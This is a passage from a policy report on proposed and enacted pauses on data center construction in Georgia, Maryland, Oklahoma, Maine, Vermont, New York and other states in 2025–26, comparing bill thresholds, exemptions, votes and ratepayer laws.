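Local pauses can also face legal challenges. In Hood County, Texas, commissioners rejected one after a state senator threatened legal action and argued that they lacked the authority, according to States Newsroom's *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* (2026). Georgia counties have a stronger legal position because the state constitution gives them zoning power, but a pause that a county keeps renewing would still be harder to defend as temporary.

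### DeKalb County, from the first vote to the ordinance

DeKalb County's commissioners voted 4–3 on July 8, 2025, to pause applications for new data centers for 100 days so staff could assess the effects of data centers in and around the county, according to Bisnow's *DeKalb County Joins Neighbors With Temporary Data Center Ban*. The pause would last until October 16 and included applications for occupancy permits and business licenses.

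The work took much longer than 100 days. Commissioners extended the pause into June 2026, then on June 9 extended it again to September 30. This gave residents and officials time to review what would become the final ordinance proposal, according to WSB-TV's *DeKalb County extends data center moratorium another 100 days* (2026). Developers had proposed several data centers in the southwest of the county, where local officials urged residents to raise their concerns about utility costs, water and noise at meetings, according to *DeKalb County data center freeze extended* (Dukes, 2026).

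The resulting rules sort data centers by size and confine the "major" and "campus" categories to land designated for industry or light industry. Smaller ones have more options. Schrock and colleagues described the rules as already adopted in June, but the county was still working on them when it extended the pause that month.

By September 30, 2026, the pause would have lasted 449 days, four and a half times its original length and almost twice as long as House Bill 1012's ban. A county that started from nothing in July 2026 might well have had no ordinance by March 2027. Later counties may need less time because they can adapt rules others have written. Georgia Tech's tracker was built for this kind of comparison (*EPIcenter Launches Georgia Data Center Ordinance Hub*).

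### Construction during the pauses

Metro Atlanta had 2,882 megawatts of data center capacity under construction in mid-2026, 52% more than a year earlier and well above the 1,803 megawatts already operating there. It passed Northern Virginia, which had 2,420 megawatts under construction, to lead CBRE's ranking for the first time. However, that ranking covers only eight major markets, and JLL's much larger total for North America includes many projects outside them.

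The local pauses had little chance to reduce construction by then, because they mainly blocked new applications while crews continued to build projects that already had permits. Many pauses also began after June. If they have an effect, it should appear as fewer projects breaking ground in 2027 and 2028. Any effect of House Bill 1012 would have been similarly delayed.

CBRE now considers community engagement as much of a constraint on development as securing power. It reports that local resistance and zoning delays have stalled projects across North America.

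The local pauses are useful evidence of how long it takes to write rules and how often officials miss their own deadlines. They are much weaker evidence of whether a statewide ban would drive companies out of Georgia, because a developer who cannot build in Cobb County can still apply in another county. Northern Virginia is a better comparison. CBRE attributes the region's slower growth to a shortage of land and difficulty getting permits, and Atlanta has long attracted projects that could not find space there. A statewide ban could likewise have sent some projects out of Georgia, though an eight-month ban would probably have moved far fewer than a lasting shortage of land.

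## The Maryland and Oklahoma bills

Maryland's House Bill 120 and Oklahoma's Senate Bill 1488, both sponsored by Republicans, would have gone further than Georgia's House Bill 1012. They would have stopped companies from building data centers, whereas Georgia's bill only stopped local governments from issuing permits, and their moratoriums could have lasted for years. Neither bill left committee, and each legislature instead passed a law on what data centers must pay for electric service.

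### Maryland's House Bill 120

The official text, the Maryland General Assembly's *Moratorium on Construction of New Data Centers* (2026), names four sponsors, led by Mark Fisher. All four are Republicans, according to The BayNet's *Temporary Pause on Maryland Data Centers*. Some news reports, including Newsweek's *Map Shows States Eyeing Data Center Bans as Maine Governor Weighs Halt*, mistakenly call the bill SB 120. The General Assembly's record lists it as a House bill, and it had no Senate counterpart.

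The Maryland bill would have barred anyone from building a data center in the state and barred state and local agencies from approving a proposal for one. It set no minimum size. Its definition of a data center, taken from the state tax code, covers buildings that house computer systems for handling "large amounts of data", without defining "large".

The Maryland bill would have allowed a project to go ahead only if it already had every federal, state and local permit it needed. A developer who had local permits to grade the land and put up a building, but was still waiting for an air permit for the backup generators, would have had to stop the whole project. Under House Bill 1012, the same developer could have used the local permits and obtained the air permit from the state.

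The ban had no end date. It would have lapsed only if the General Assembly passed a law with two requirements for new data centers:

- Each data center would have to be next to a new or existing natural gas plant, nuclear plant or small modular reactor, an arrangement called co-location.
- The plant would have to add at least as much generating capacity as the data center needed.

A 300-megawatt data center would therefore have needed at least 300 megawatts of new capacity beside it. A solar farm with batteries would not have counted. Legislators could have repealed the ban at any time, but it would have ended automatically only if they enacted a law that favored gas and nuclear power.

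The sponsors wrote House Bill 120 as an emergency measure that would have taken effect as soon as it was enacted and left developers less time to rush for permits than Georgia's grace period did. But an emergency bill needs three-fifths of all members in each chamber, or 85 of 141 delegates and 29 of 47 senators. Democrats hold large majorities in both.

### Would a Maryland pause have lowered electricity bills?

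According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Moratorium on Construction of New Data Centers* (2026), Maryland's proposed moratorium might lower household electricity rates, but the department's analysts could not estimate by how much. They reasoned that fewer data centers would reduce the costs of generating capacity, transmission and wholesale energy, all of which feed into household rates.

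However, they also reported a warning from the Office of People's Counsel, the state agency that represents household utility customers. Maryland belongs to PJM, a regional grid and power market that covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. If the ban pushed a data center from Maryland into another part of PJM, the state would lose the tax revenue, and the data center's demand could still raise Maryland's rates.

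This objection is weaker in Georgia, where Georgia Power plans and builds plants mainly for its own customers, so a long pause could reduce how much it needs to build. Maryland has much less control over its costs, particularly since PJM also includes Northern Virginia.

### Opposition from both sides

The House Environment and Transportation Committee held a hearing on the bill on February 3, 2026. The Data Center Coalition and the Montgomery County Chamber of Commerce opposed it, as expected. But the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) also lists environmental groups as opponents, including Nature Forward, HoCo Climate Action and Food & Water Watch.

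Food & Water Watch led more than 250 groups in a 2025 letter calling for a halt to data center construction, but it opposed the halt in the Maryland bill because of the condition for ending it. In *MD House Considering Bill Encouraging Gas & Nuclear to Power Data Centers* (2026), it warned that the bill would lead to "substantial new dirty energy buildout". ShoreRivers, another environmental group, supported the bill but wanted amendments.

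The committee never sent the bill to the full House, and it died when the session ended on April 13. The Maryland Tech Council (2026), an industry group, attributed its failure to "stiff opposition". That is plausible, but the bill had little chance anyway. Its sponsors belonged to the minority party and needed a three-fifths vote, and the condition they chose lost them the support of the groups most likely to back a pause.

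### What Maryland passed instead

Maryland had already ordered a study of the environmental, energy and economic effects of data centers. Governor Wes Moore, a Democrat, vetoed the 2025 bill requiring it, but legislators overrode the veto in a special session that year, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Data Center Impact Analysis and Report* (2025). Two state agencies and the University of Maryland's business school were to conduct the study, with a final report due on September 1, 2026.

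A separate 2025 law required utilities to set special rates for customers whose demand is at least 100 megawatts and whose load factor (average demand divided by peak demand) is above 80%. The special rates would not apply to a data center that peaked at 120 megawatts but averaged 90, because its load factor would be 75%. The Office of People's Counsel objected that the 100-megawatt threshold left out many data centers that could still affect household bills.

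On the last day of the 2026 session, legislators passed a broader law, the Utility RELIEF Act, which Moore and legislative leaders had introduced as a package of energy measures. The act makes data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need and widens the definition of a large-load customer, according to Capital News Service's *Battles over data centers intensify in the State House and communities* (2026). "Data centers are done dictating what rules they will follow," Moore told reporters.

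Even if a Maryland data center pays for its own grid upgrades, such as power lines, it can still push up wholesale prices for everyone in the PJM region, which is the problem the Office of People's Counsel raised.

Demands for a pause continued after the act. One activist in Prince George's County, outside Washington, D.C., had collected 23,000 signatures on a petition and told Capital News Service that her group would vote for candidates who backed a statewide moratorium or ban. The county adopted a two-year pause in July, according to Inside Climate News' *Maryland County Adopts a Two-year Moratorium on Data Center Development*. In September, less than two months before he was up for reelection, Moore proposed new rules for data centers but no pause, Willis and Wintrode (2026) reported in *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*.

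### A second attempt in Maryland

In December 2026, Maryland Senator Mary Washington, a Democrat from the Baltimore area, was drafting a bill to pause approvals of data centers that would use 10 megawatts or more for three years. Focal News' *Maryland Sen. Mary Washington Proposes Three-Year Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026) reported that the wording was not final. Maryland's legislative session opens on January 13, 2027.

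Ten megawatts can power roughly 170 AI racks at about 60 kilowatts each, not counting cooling. The threshold would exempt a college's small computing center but cover almost any data center built for AI.

Washington wants the state to write rules before it approves more projects. She also wants one statewide standard so that developers cannot "shop for communities" with weaker protections. This is also the AI Now Institute's main argument for statewide pauses. When asked whether a pause would send business to other states, Washington cited a Baltimore County study that found data centers provide about half a job per acre, compared with 13 for warehouses. The comparison leaves out property tax and assumes that a warehouse company wants the same land.

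Washington's proposal has better prospects than House Bill 120 did. She belongs to the majority party, and environmental groups could support a pause that does not depend on new gas plants. But opponents can ask why Maryland needs three more years when the state's study was due in September 2026. Data centers could also still move elsewhere in PJM.

### Oklahoma's Senate Bill 1488

Kendal Sacchieri, a Republican state senator from Blanchard, Oklahoma, proposed a ban on building or establishing data centers until November 1, 2029. The bill covered only facilities designed for a load of 100 megawatts or more, according to BillTrack50's *SB1488* (2026). Reuters' *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026) describes it as a moratorium on new data centers without mentioning the minimum size.

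During the ban, the Oklahoma Corporation Commission, a three-member body that regulates the state's large utilities, would have studied where data centers should go and how they affect water supplies, utility rates and property values. It would then have recommended regulations to the legislature, including rules on where data center components come from, according to Taylor's *Bill Summary* (2026). The water study was to cover aquifers, streams, lakes and wastewater plants. Cooper, in *Senate Fiscal Summary*, put the cost at $300,000 to $400,000.

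This design fit the stated purpose of a pause better than House Bill 1012 did. It funded research by an agency that knew the utilities, and the ban would have lasted about three years, long enough for the commission to finish and for legislators to act on its findings. Sacchieri argued that the state should understand the effects "before we make irreversible decisions" about data centers, according to the Oklahoma Senate's *Senator Sacchieri Files Legislation to Address Unknown Impacts of Data Centers*.

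The bill still did not pass. On February 3, the Senate referred it to the Rules Committee, with the Appropriations Committee to follow. FastDemocracy's *SB 1488* (2026) lists no votes and only one later action, on April 14, when a House member signed on as co-author. BillTrack50 marks the bill dead on May 14.

Party control helps explain why moratoriums failed in Georgia and Maryland, where most or all of the sponsors were in the minority party, but not in Oklahoma, where Republicans dominate the legislature and a Republican sponsored the bill. A more likely reason is that legislative leaders preferred to charge data centers for the costs they impose and let construction continue.

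*Proposed Legislation Pending in Oklahoma State Legislature* (2026), by the law firm Foley & Lardner, reports that the industry will be watching for a similar bill in 2027.

### The law Oklahoma passed

House Bill 2992 began as a "shell bill", with a subject but no details, according to The Frontier's *From limiting tax breaks to moratoriums, Oklahoma legislators eye new rules*. The bill's author, Republican Brad Boles, chaired the House's energy and natural resources oversight committee and was running for a seat on the Corporation Commission. The House passed the bill 92–2 in March. The Senate added disclosure requirements and passed it unanimously in April, and Governor Kevin Stitt signed it on May 11.

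The law applies to customers with a peak demand of 75 megawatts or more. The North Dakota Legislature's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026), a memo for a committee studying the issue, describes its main provisions:

- Every electric utility must have separate rates and terms of service for these customers.
- The terms must run for at least ten years.
- A customer that buys land must notify the Corporation Commission, the county commissioners and adjacent property owners within 60 days.

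The law resembles Georgia's House Bill 1063, which would also have put protective contract terms into state law. Both states had started on such protections without a new law. Georgia's PSC had its 2025 rule, and Oklahoma's two largest utilities were already preparing special rates when Stitt signed the bill, according to KGOU's *Stitt signs bill to prevent higher utility costs from data centers* (2026).

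Georgia's version died after the Senate combined contract terms with an end to tax exemptions. In Oklahoma, House Speaker Kyle Hilbert put limits on data center tax incentives in a separate bill, so a dispute over taxes could not block ratepayer protection.

Murphy wrote in *Ratepayer Protections Signed Into Law* that Oklahomans' utility bills "won't go up" because of data centers' energy use. That claim is too strong because, as in Georgia, new power plants can outlast the data centers' contracts by decades, which could leave other customers paying for them.

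The notice requirement is also modest. Neighbors may not hear of a purchase until two months later. Developers who miss the deadline face a fine of $1,500 a day, so one who is 100 days late would owe $150,000, very little for a project worth billions.

### Which state was first

Legislative records show that at least four other states had bills for a statewide moratorium on data centers before Romman filed Georgia's on January 16, 2026, though Georgia's is often described as the first.

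| State and bill | Earliest date on record | First reading or scheduled introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland HB 120 | October 24, 2025 | January 14, 2026 |
| New Hampshire HB 1265 | December 1, 2025 | January 7, 2026 |
| Vermont S.205 | January 6, 2026 | January 6, 2026 |
| Oklahoma SB 1488 | January 9, 2026 | February 2, 2026 |
| Georgia HB 1012 | January 16, 2026 | January 27, 2026 |

The Maryland sponsors requested their bill on October 24, and the legislature's record gives the same day for its filing, so the text may not have been public until later. The Oklahoma date comes from Taylor's summary for the state Senate. Even if the summary came before the formal filing, Sacchieri had to file by January 15, the deadline reported by KGOU (2026).

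Georgia was therefore fifth of these states by filing date and fourth by first reading. Vermont's bill applied only to AI data centers above 100 megawatts, but New Hampshire's would have banned all new data centers for a year, according to Reuters. Open States' *HB 1265* (2025) shows the New Hampshire bill on record more than six weeks before Georgia's. The New Hampshire House killed it on March 11 after a committee voted 15–0 against it, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 1265* (2025).

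### The three bills compared

| | Georgia HB 1012 | Maryland HB 120 | Oklahoma SB 1488 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsor | Ruwa Romman, Democrat | Mark Fisher, Republican | Kendal Sacchieri, Republican |
| What it would have banned | Local permits | Construction, and state and local approvals | Building or establishing data centers |
| Minimum size | None | None | 100 MW |
| End of the ban | March 1, 2027 | Passage of a co-location law | November 1, 2029 |
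| Study in the bill | None | None | By the Corporation Commission |
| Where it stopped | House committee | House committee | Senate committee |
| Data center law passed in 2026 | None | Utility RELIEF Act | House Bill 2992 |

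## Maine, Vermont and New York: the states that went further

In April 2026 Maine's legislature became the first in the country to pass a statewide pause on large data centers, and New York's followed in June. Vermont's legislature passed a bill that set strict conditions for building them but did not include a pause. The governors of Maine and Vermont vetoed those bills. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, did not sign her state's bill, but on July 14 she ordered a narrower pause on state environmental permits. It was the first statewide pause in the country to take effect.

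### Maine's LD 307

LD 307 would have stopped towns and state agencies from approving any data center with a load of 20 megawatts or more before November 1, 2027. Under the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, they also could not have accepted applications before then. House Bill 1012 had no rule against accepting applications. Maine developers would have had to start applying after the moratorium ended, so their projects would have been delayed for longer than the moratorium itself.

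Unlike House Bill 1012, LD 307 covered only facilities that "primarily" contain computing equipment. Its 20-megawatt threshold would have exempted small data centers but not one planned Maine project. LiquidCool Solutions, a Minnesota company, had arranged for 26 megawatts at a warehouse on the former Loring Air Force Base, according to The County's *Maine’s proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring*. The company could presumably have gone ahead by keeping the first phase just under 20 megawatts.

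LD 307 would also have created a council to study how data centers affect electricity rates, the grid and the environment. The state's energy commissioner would have led it, with 13 other members from state agencies, utilities, towns, the Wabanaki Alliance, an environmental group and a labor union. Its report was due on February 1, 2027, which would have given legislators nine months to act on it before the ban ended. Georgia's House Bill 1059 scheduled its ban to end before its own report was due. Maine's council would have been cheap, at $95,000 for outside help.

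Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that the sponsor, Democrat Melanie Sachs, wanted to avoid the experience of states where the industry had grown faster than policy. On April 14 the House passed the bill 79–62 and the Senate passed it 21–13, according to the Sun Journal.

### The veto over a mill in Jay

Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed LD 307 on April 24 because of a data center planned in the town of Jay. The Androscoggin Mill there had closed in 2023, and the town had worked for two years on a $550 million plan to turn the site into a data center. In her veto letter, published by the Office of the Governor of Maine (2026), Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" and wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay.

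Mills expected the project to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The second figure is high, given that Georgia's active data centers average about 30 permanent employees each. The town would also have gained property tax revenue, and earlier attempts to redevelop the mill had failed. The county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had written to Mills in support of the project.

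Legislators had a version of the bill that might have avoided the veto. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* had the same threshold and end date, but it let developers ask the state's Public Utilities Commission for an exemption. To get one, a developer had to show, among other things, that:

- it already controlled the site when the law took effect;
- it had a binding agreement to connect to the grid, or the utility had confirmed in writing that the site had enough power without upgrades that other customers would pay for;
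- it could line up financing and a construction contract promptly;
- the data center would not materially raise electricity costs or harm local water supplies.

The Jay project seems to fit these tests well. Mills said it was under contract and would reuse the mill's buildings, water and electrical equipment. However, the commission would have had to hold a trial-like proceeding for each request, and it wanted $201,608 for consultants. The exemption would also have been open to any developer who met the tests, whereas Mills asked for one only for Jay.

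The legislature failed to override the veto, and LegiScan's *ME LD307* lists the bill's last action on April 29. An override takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. With the same turnout as on April 14, supporters would have needed 94 votes in the House, 15 more than the bill had received, and 23 in the Senate, two more than it had received.

Mills then set up an advisory council by executive order, so Maine got its study without the pause. The council's final report is due by January 29, 2027. Nicole Grohoski, a Democratic state senator, has resubmitted the ban with the same end date, according to Butts (2026), in *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*, a release from Maine's Senate Democrats. Grohoski is counting on a new legislature and a new governor, Hannah Pingree. But as an emergency measure, the bill needs two-thirds of both chambers to take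 effect immediately. If it passed by a smaller margin, it would take effect later, and little of the pause would be left by November. Several Maine towns, including Wells, Eliot and Wiscasset, have adopted their own restrictions.

### Vermont's conditions

Vermont's H.727 would have regulated large data centers without stopping them. It would have required a detailed state review of each project and protected other customers from the project's electricity costs. James, who chairs the House committee that worked on the bill, writes in *Governor Scott’s misguided data-center veto* that it also required an annual payment, which the utility would spend on helping Vermonters, especially those near the data center, use less fossil fuel and cut their energy bills. A separate bill, S.205, would have paused large AI data centers until 2030, but it did not advance.

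Opponents thought the conditions alone would keep the industry away. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, predicted "endless permitting, costly mandates, and punitive fees".

Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed H.727 on May 28. In his letter, printed in Vermont Business Magazine's *Scott vetoes data center bill H.727*, he made two main arguments. One was that Vermont could already prevent harm through its development law (Act 250), its utility commission, environmental permits and local zoning. The other was that the bill would worry manufacturers that also use a lot of power, such as semiconductor companies, and could send their jobs elsewhere.

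The first argument has some force, since a utility commission can set protective terms without a new law, as Georgia's did in 2025. The second is weaker. *The data center bill excuse you may be hearing*, by VPIRG, a Vermont consumer and environmental group that supported the bill, points out that many states regulate every customer with a large load, while Vermont's legislators deliberately limited H.727 to data centers. The bill's rules would not have applied to other companies, so Scott's objection was to the signal it would send them.

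The House voted 83–52 on May 29 to override the veto, seven votes short of two-thirds. Every Republican present voted with the governor. Many members were absent, but their votes could not have changed the result, because 52 votes uphold a veto even when all 150 members vote.

The House had approved the bill by voice vote, according to the Conservation Law Foundation's *Governor Scott Vetoes Bill Protecting Vermonters from Unchecked Data Center Development* (2026), so House Republicans had not yet had to go on record. That may help explain the result, which otherwise seems odd for a bill that had passed the Senate 26–3 and won near-unanimous support in the House.

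### The New York bill

New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, 2026, in the last hours of its session. The vote was 102–39 in the Assembly and 44–16 in the Senate, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* gives the Senate vote as 43–17.

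New York's bill would stop the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) for one year from issuing permits for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more. It would not affect local permits, approvals from other state agencies, or projects already under construction. An earlier, much broader bill would have barred state and local permits "of any kind" until at least 90 days after regulators had written new rules, DLA Piper (2026) reported in February. Advocates had wanted a three-year pause, and Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the final bill a compromise, according to WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026).

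DEC would have 18 months to study data centers' effects on energy, water, farmland and nearby communities, so the shorter pause could end six months before the study did.

Most of the bill would outlast the pause. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval* lists its permanent requirements, which include:

- a public hearing in the host community at least three months before DEC issues a permit, at the developer's expense;
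- a separate class of electric and water rates for large data centers;
- renewable energy for a third of a data center's power from 2030, rising to 90% from 2040;
- prevailing wages on construction;
- programs that benefit the host community, paid for by the data center.

The rate class would go further than anything Georgia considered. Large data centers would have to pay for grid upgrades and for any increase in energy prices their demand causes. Regulators would find the price increase hard to measure because many things affect energy prices at once.

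Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition said the pause would signal that New York was "closed for business", the same phrase she had used about Georgia's tax bill. Ed Nadeau, the head of the state's pipe trades union, objected only to the bill's freeze. "We want these jobs," he said in *New York state gets one step closer to a data center moratorium* (Dalban, 2026). Kristen Gonzalez, the Democratic senator who sponsored the bill, replied that data centers create few jobs for the money spent on them and that improving the grid would also employ construction workers.

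### Executive Order 62

Hochul, a Democrat who was up for reelection, had said in the spring that municipalities should decide on data centers. On July 14 she signed Executive Order 62, which pauses some state permits for data centers that use, or could use, 50 megawatts or more. Requests from data centers to connect to New York's grid had reached nearly 12 gigawatts by May, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

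The order covers DEC's "discretionary" permits, those the agency can refuse or attach conditions to after weighing the merits. They can include air, water and wetlands permits. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* explains that the order does not cover approvals DEC must grant if an applicant meets fixed rules, such as registrations or coverage under an existing general permit for water discharges. A data center that needed only those approvals and local permits could still go ahead, but that would probably be rare at this size because the backup generators alone are likely to need a full air permit.

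DEC must set aside new applications and any that were incomplete on July 14. It can also require applicants to state in writing whether their project involves a data center, which makes it harder to present a data center as another kind of project. Data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt.

New York's pause ends when the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, finishes an environmental impact statement on data centers. Lawyers disagree on whether the statement has a deadline. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, write that the final statement is due within 12 months. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026) finds no deadline in the order. Both tie the end of the pause to the statement, not a date, so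 the year in the usual description, "one-year moratorium", is a target. A 100-day pause in DeKalb County, Georgia, lasted well over a year, which suggests that New York could miss that target.

The order also settles less about electricity costs than the bill does. It directs the Department of Public Service to consider ways of making data centers pay, such as a fund for grid improvements, but does not require separate rates. The department must hold a technical conference by the end of 2026 and publish a proposal for large customers by February 12, 2027.

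### The legal basis for the order

Hochul relied on her power as governor to direct state agencies and on New York's State Environmental Quality Review Act, which requires agencies to consider a project's environmental effects before they approve it. The act also allows a "generic" impact statement, which covers a whole class of projects. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), DEC postpones its reviews of individual projects while the Department of Public Service prepares a generic statement on data centers.

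The limits of Hochul's executive power explain much of what the order covers. She could tell DEC to wait, but she could not use the same power to stop a town from issuing a building permit. She also could not impose the bill's wage and renewable energy requirements, which need a law.

It is unsettled whether a governor can tell an agency to stop processing applications. Davis Wright Tremaine also asks whether the order amounts to a new regulation, which would normally require a formal process with public comment. Developers who have spent heavily might also claim a vested right to proceed. Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* described lawsuits as likely, though nobody had filed one at publication. The order is easier to defend because it spares completed applications and gives DEC a reason to wait, but a long delay in the impact statement would weaken that defense.

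Whether a governor of Georgia could do the same depends on that state's own laws.

### The bill in December 2026

Hochul could still sign the bill after issuing the order. Her staff told Axios in July that she had chosen an order because it was faster and would keep negotiating with Gonzalez, who supported that approach (*New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight*, 2026). Assemblymember Anna Kelles called the order a step in the right direction but also wanted the bill, partly because the bill covers data centers between 20 and 50 megawatts (Kelles, in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*).

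The bill was still awaiting Governor Hochul's decision in September, according to *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026). *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that Gonzalez spoke at a rally on December 2, as the bill was on its way to the governor's desk. New York's legislature and governor often agree on when to deliver a bill, so one passed in June can still be undecided in December.

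Hochul can sign the bill, veto it, or sign it on the condition that legislators amend it. If she does nothing for 30 days after receiving it, the bill dies, according to *New York Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor’s Signature* (Rudin and Shparber, 2026).

Hodgson Russ expected a veto by the end of the year. A conditional signature also seems possible, since both sides described their talks as friendly. If Hochul signed the bill in December without changing its pause, that pause would run until December 2027, about five months past the target date for ending her own.

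### Size, exemptions and the choice of permits

| | Georgia HB 1012 | Maine LD 307 | New York bill | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | None | 20 MW | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| Permits halted | Local | State and local | DEC | Discretionary DEC |
| What could continue | Work under permits issued before July 1, 2026 | Work under permits already issued | Projects under construction when the law takes effect | Applications complete by July 14, 2026 |
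| End of the pause | March 1, 2027 | November 1, 2027 | One year after signing | Completion of the impact statement |

The choice between a 20-megawatt and a 50-megawatt threshold matters less in New York than one might expect from the debate over it. The Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research center in Albany, describes five proposed data centers in the state, in Lysander, Tonawanda, Massena, Ilion and Albany. They range from 180 to 635 megawatts, so either threshold would cover all of them. Even the Albany project, which its developer presents as a smaller facility for local customers, is more than three times the order's minimum. In Maine, where projects are much smaller, a 50-megawatt threshold would not have covered the Loring data center.

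A threshold also gives developers a reason to split a large project into smaller ones. Maine's Amendment B would have combined the demand of all data centers on neighboring land with the same owner, but the version that passed did not include that rule.

Exemptions for projects under way mattered more, because they determined the outcome of the Maine bill. The Jay project had several permits but apparently still needed others. House Bill 1012's exemption protected only individual permits, so it would not have saved the project. New York's bill might not have either, since construction on the data center had not started. Executive Order 62 would have exempted the project only if its remaining state applications were complete. An exemption based on a site, a power supply and financing, like the one in Amendment B, comes closest to protecting a project that a company has committed to but not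 yet begun to build.

Such an exemption also weakens a pause, because the more advanced projects are often the largest source of new demand in the next few years. Developers with money and land would be best placed to qualify. Mills could ask for an exemption without weakening the pause much because Maine had few large projects. In Georgia, where many more projects were well advanced, a similar exemption could have covered much of what a pause was meant to delay.

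Like the data center planned in Jay, two proposed in New York would occupy old industrial sites. Tonawanda's would replace a coke plant, and Ilion's would use much of a former Remington Arms factory. Neither New York measure exempts a project because of its location, and neither project has the strong local support that Mills cited in Jay. Hundreds of Tonawanda residents attended a meeting about the proposal in June, and some called for a statewide moratorium.

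A pause's reach depends on whether it covers state or local permits. A ban on local permits, as in Georgia's bill, affects almost every new building, but it takes decisions away from towns and counties that may want a data center. New York's approach leaves those decisions to local governments. They can refuse a project or adopt their own pause, such as the six-month one Lysander adopted in May, but they can also grant zoning and building approvals while DEC's permits are on hold. A developer could then be ready to build soon after the state pause ended.

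Because LD 307 covered both kinds of permits, it left the fewest ways around the moratorium, but it also left local officials in Jay no way to approve a project they wanted.

### Texas

Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, used a different approval, the grid connection, to slow data centers. On August 3, 2026, he ordered an audit of every data center seeking to connect to the main Texas grid and told regulators not to let any of them move forward until the audit was done (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). Projects that do not meet the audit's requirements will be denied a connection.

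Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) distinguishes the Texas pause from a moratorium, though Beveridge & Diamond calls it one. In practice, a project that needs grid power has to wait either way. The main difference is that the audit is meant to check projects already in line, not to give the state time to write new environmental or zoning rules.

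### The national count

Fifteen states had moratorium bills in the 2025–26 sessions, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by the North Dakota Legislature. The Rockefeller Institute found 14 by June. Its list includes Michigan but not Delaware, which would bring the total to 15.

Only Maine's and New York's legislatures passed a moratorium, and neither bill had become law by early December. Bills failed in Georgia, Maryland, Minnesota, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Wisconsin. A Virginia House subcommittee postponed the state's bill to 2027. The other bills had not passed by July, and Michigan's governor had promised a veto, according to an opponent of the New York bill quoted in the New York State Assembly's *Assemblyman Gray Calls on the Governor to Veto A11560*.

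The proposals varied widely in the size of data center they covered. Of the Rockefeller Institute's 14 states, four had bills with no minimum size, and four had bills that covered only data centers of 100 megawatts or more. Three of the four 100-megawatt bills failed outright despite their high threshold, and the fourth was Vermont's S.205.

States were much more willing to regulate what data centers pay. Alabama, Florida, Maryland, Nebraska, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Tennessee enacted laws to do so in 2026. Florida's law bars utilities from charging households and small businesses for the cost of serving data centers. The original version of Georgia's Senate Bill 34 would have given households similar protection. South Dakota rejected a pause but required data centers of 10 megawatts or more to repay the costs they cause, even if they leave or sharply reduce their power use.

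### The federal and Virginia proposals

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill for a national pause on AI data centers. It would halt their construction and upgrading until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that expressly ended the pause, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June.

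A national pause would stop developers from moving to another state to avoid it, though they could still build abroad. But the pause in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill has no end date. The law that Sanders wants before the pause is lifted would go far beyond electricity and land to protect workers and consumers from AI, so a disagreement over any part of it could keep the ban in place. In *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), carried by PBS News, the Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

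Virginia is a more realistic test in 2027. In October 2026, a state senator from Loudoun County, the center of the Northern Virginia industry, filed a bill to stop approving new data centers for three years (Thompson, 2026, *State Senator Files Legislation for Three-Year Moratorium on New Data Centers*). The postponed House bill, by Democrat Irene Shin, would instead pause approvals until utilities had connected the data centers already waiting for power, or until July 2028.

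Support in Virginia comes from both parties. WTKR's *Virginia state senator calls for data center moratorium* reported that Glen Sturtevant, a Republican state senator, asked Governor Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, to halt approvals by executive order. A pause in Virginia would probably affect Georgia more than one in New York or Maine, because Atlanta already takes overflow from Northern Virginia.

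## Georgia from June to December 2026: the election and the plans for 2027

House Bill 1012 failed in April 2026, but a statewide pause became one of the main issues in that year's race for governor. In July, OpenAI announced a $20 billion campus near Savannah, and in August Senator Raphael Warnock called for a pause. In November, Georgians elected Keisha Lance Bottoms, who had campaigned on a pause. She takes office in January 2027 with a Democratic House and a Republican Senate, and she has little power to stop local permits on her own.

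### OpenAI's plan for Effingham County

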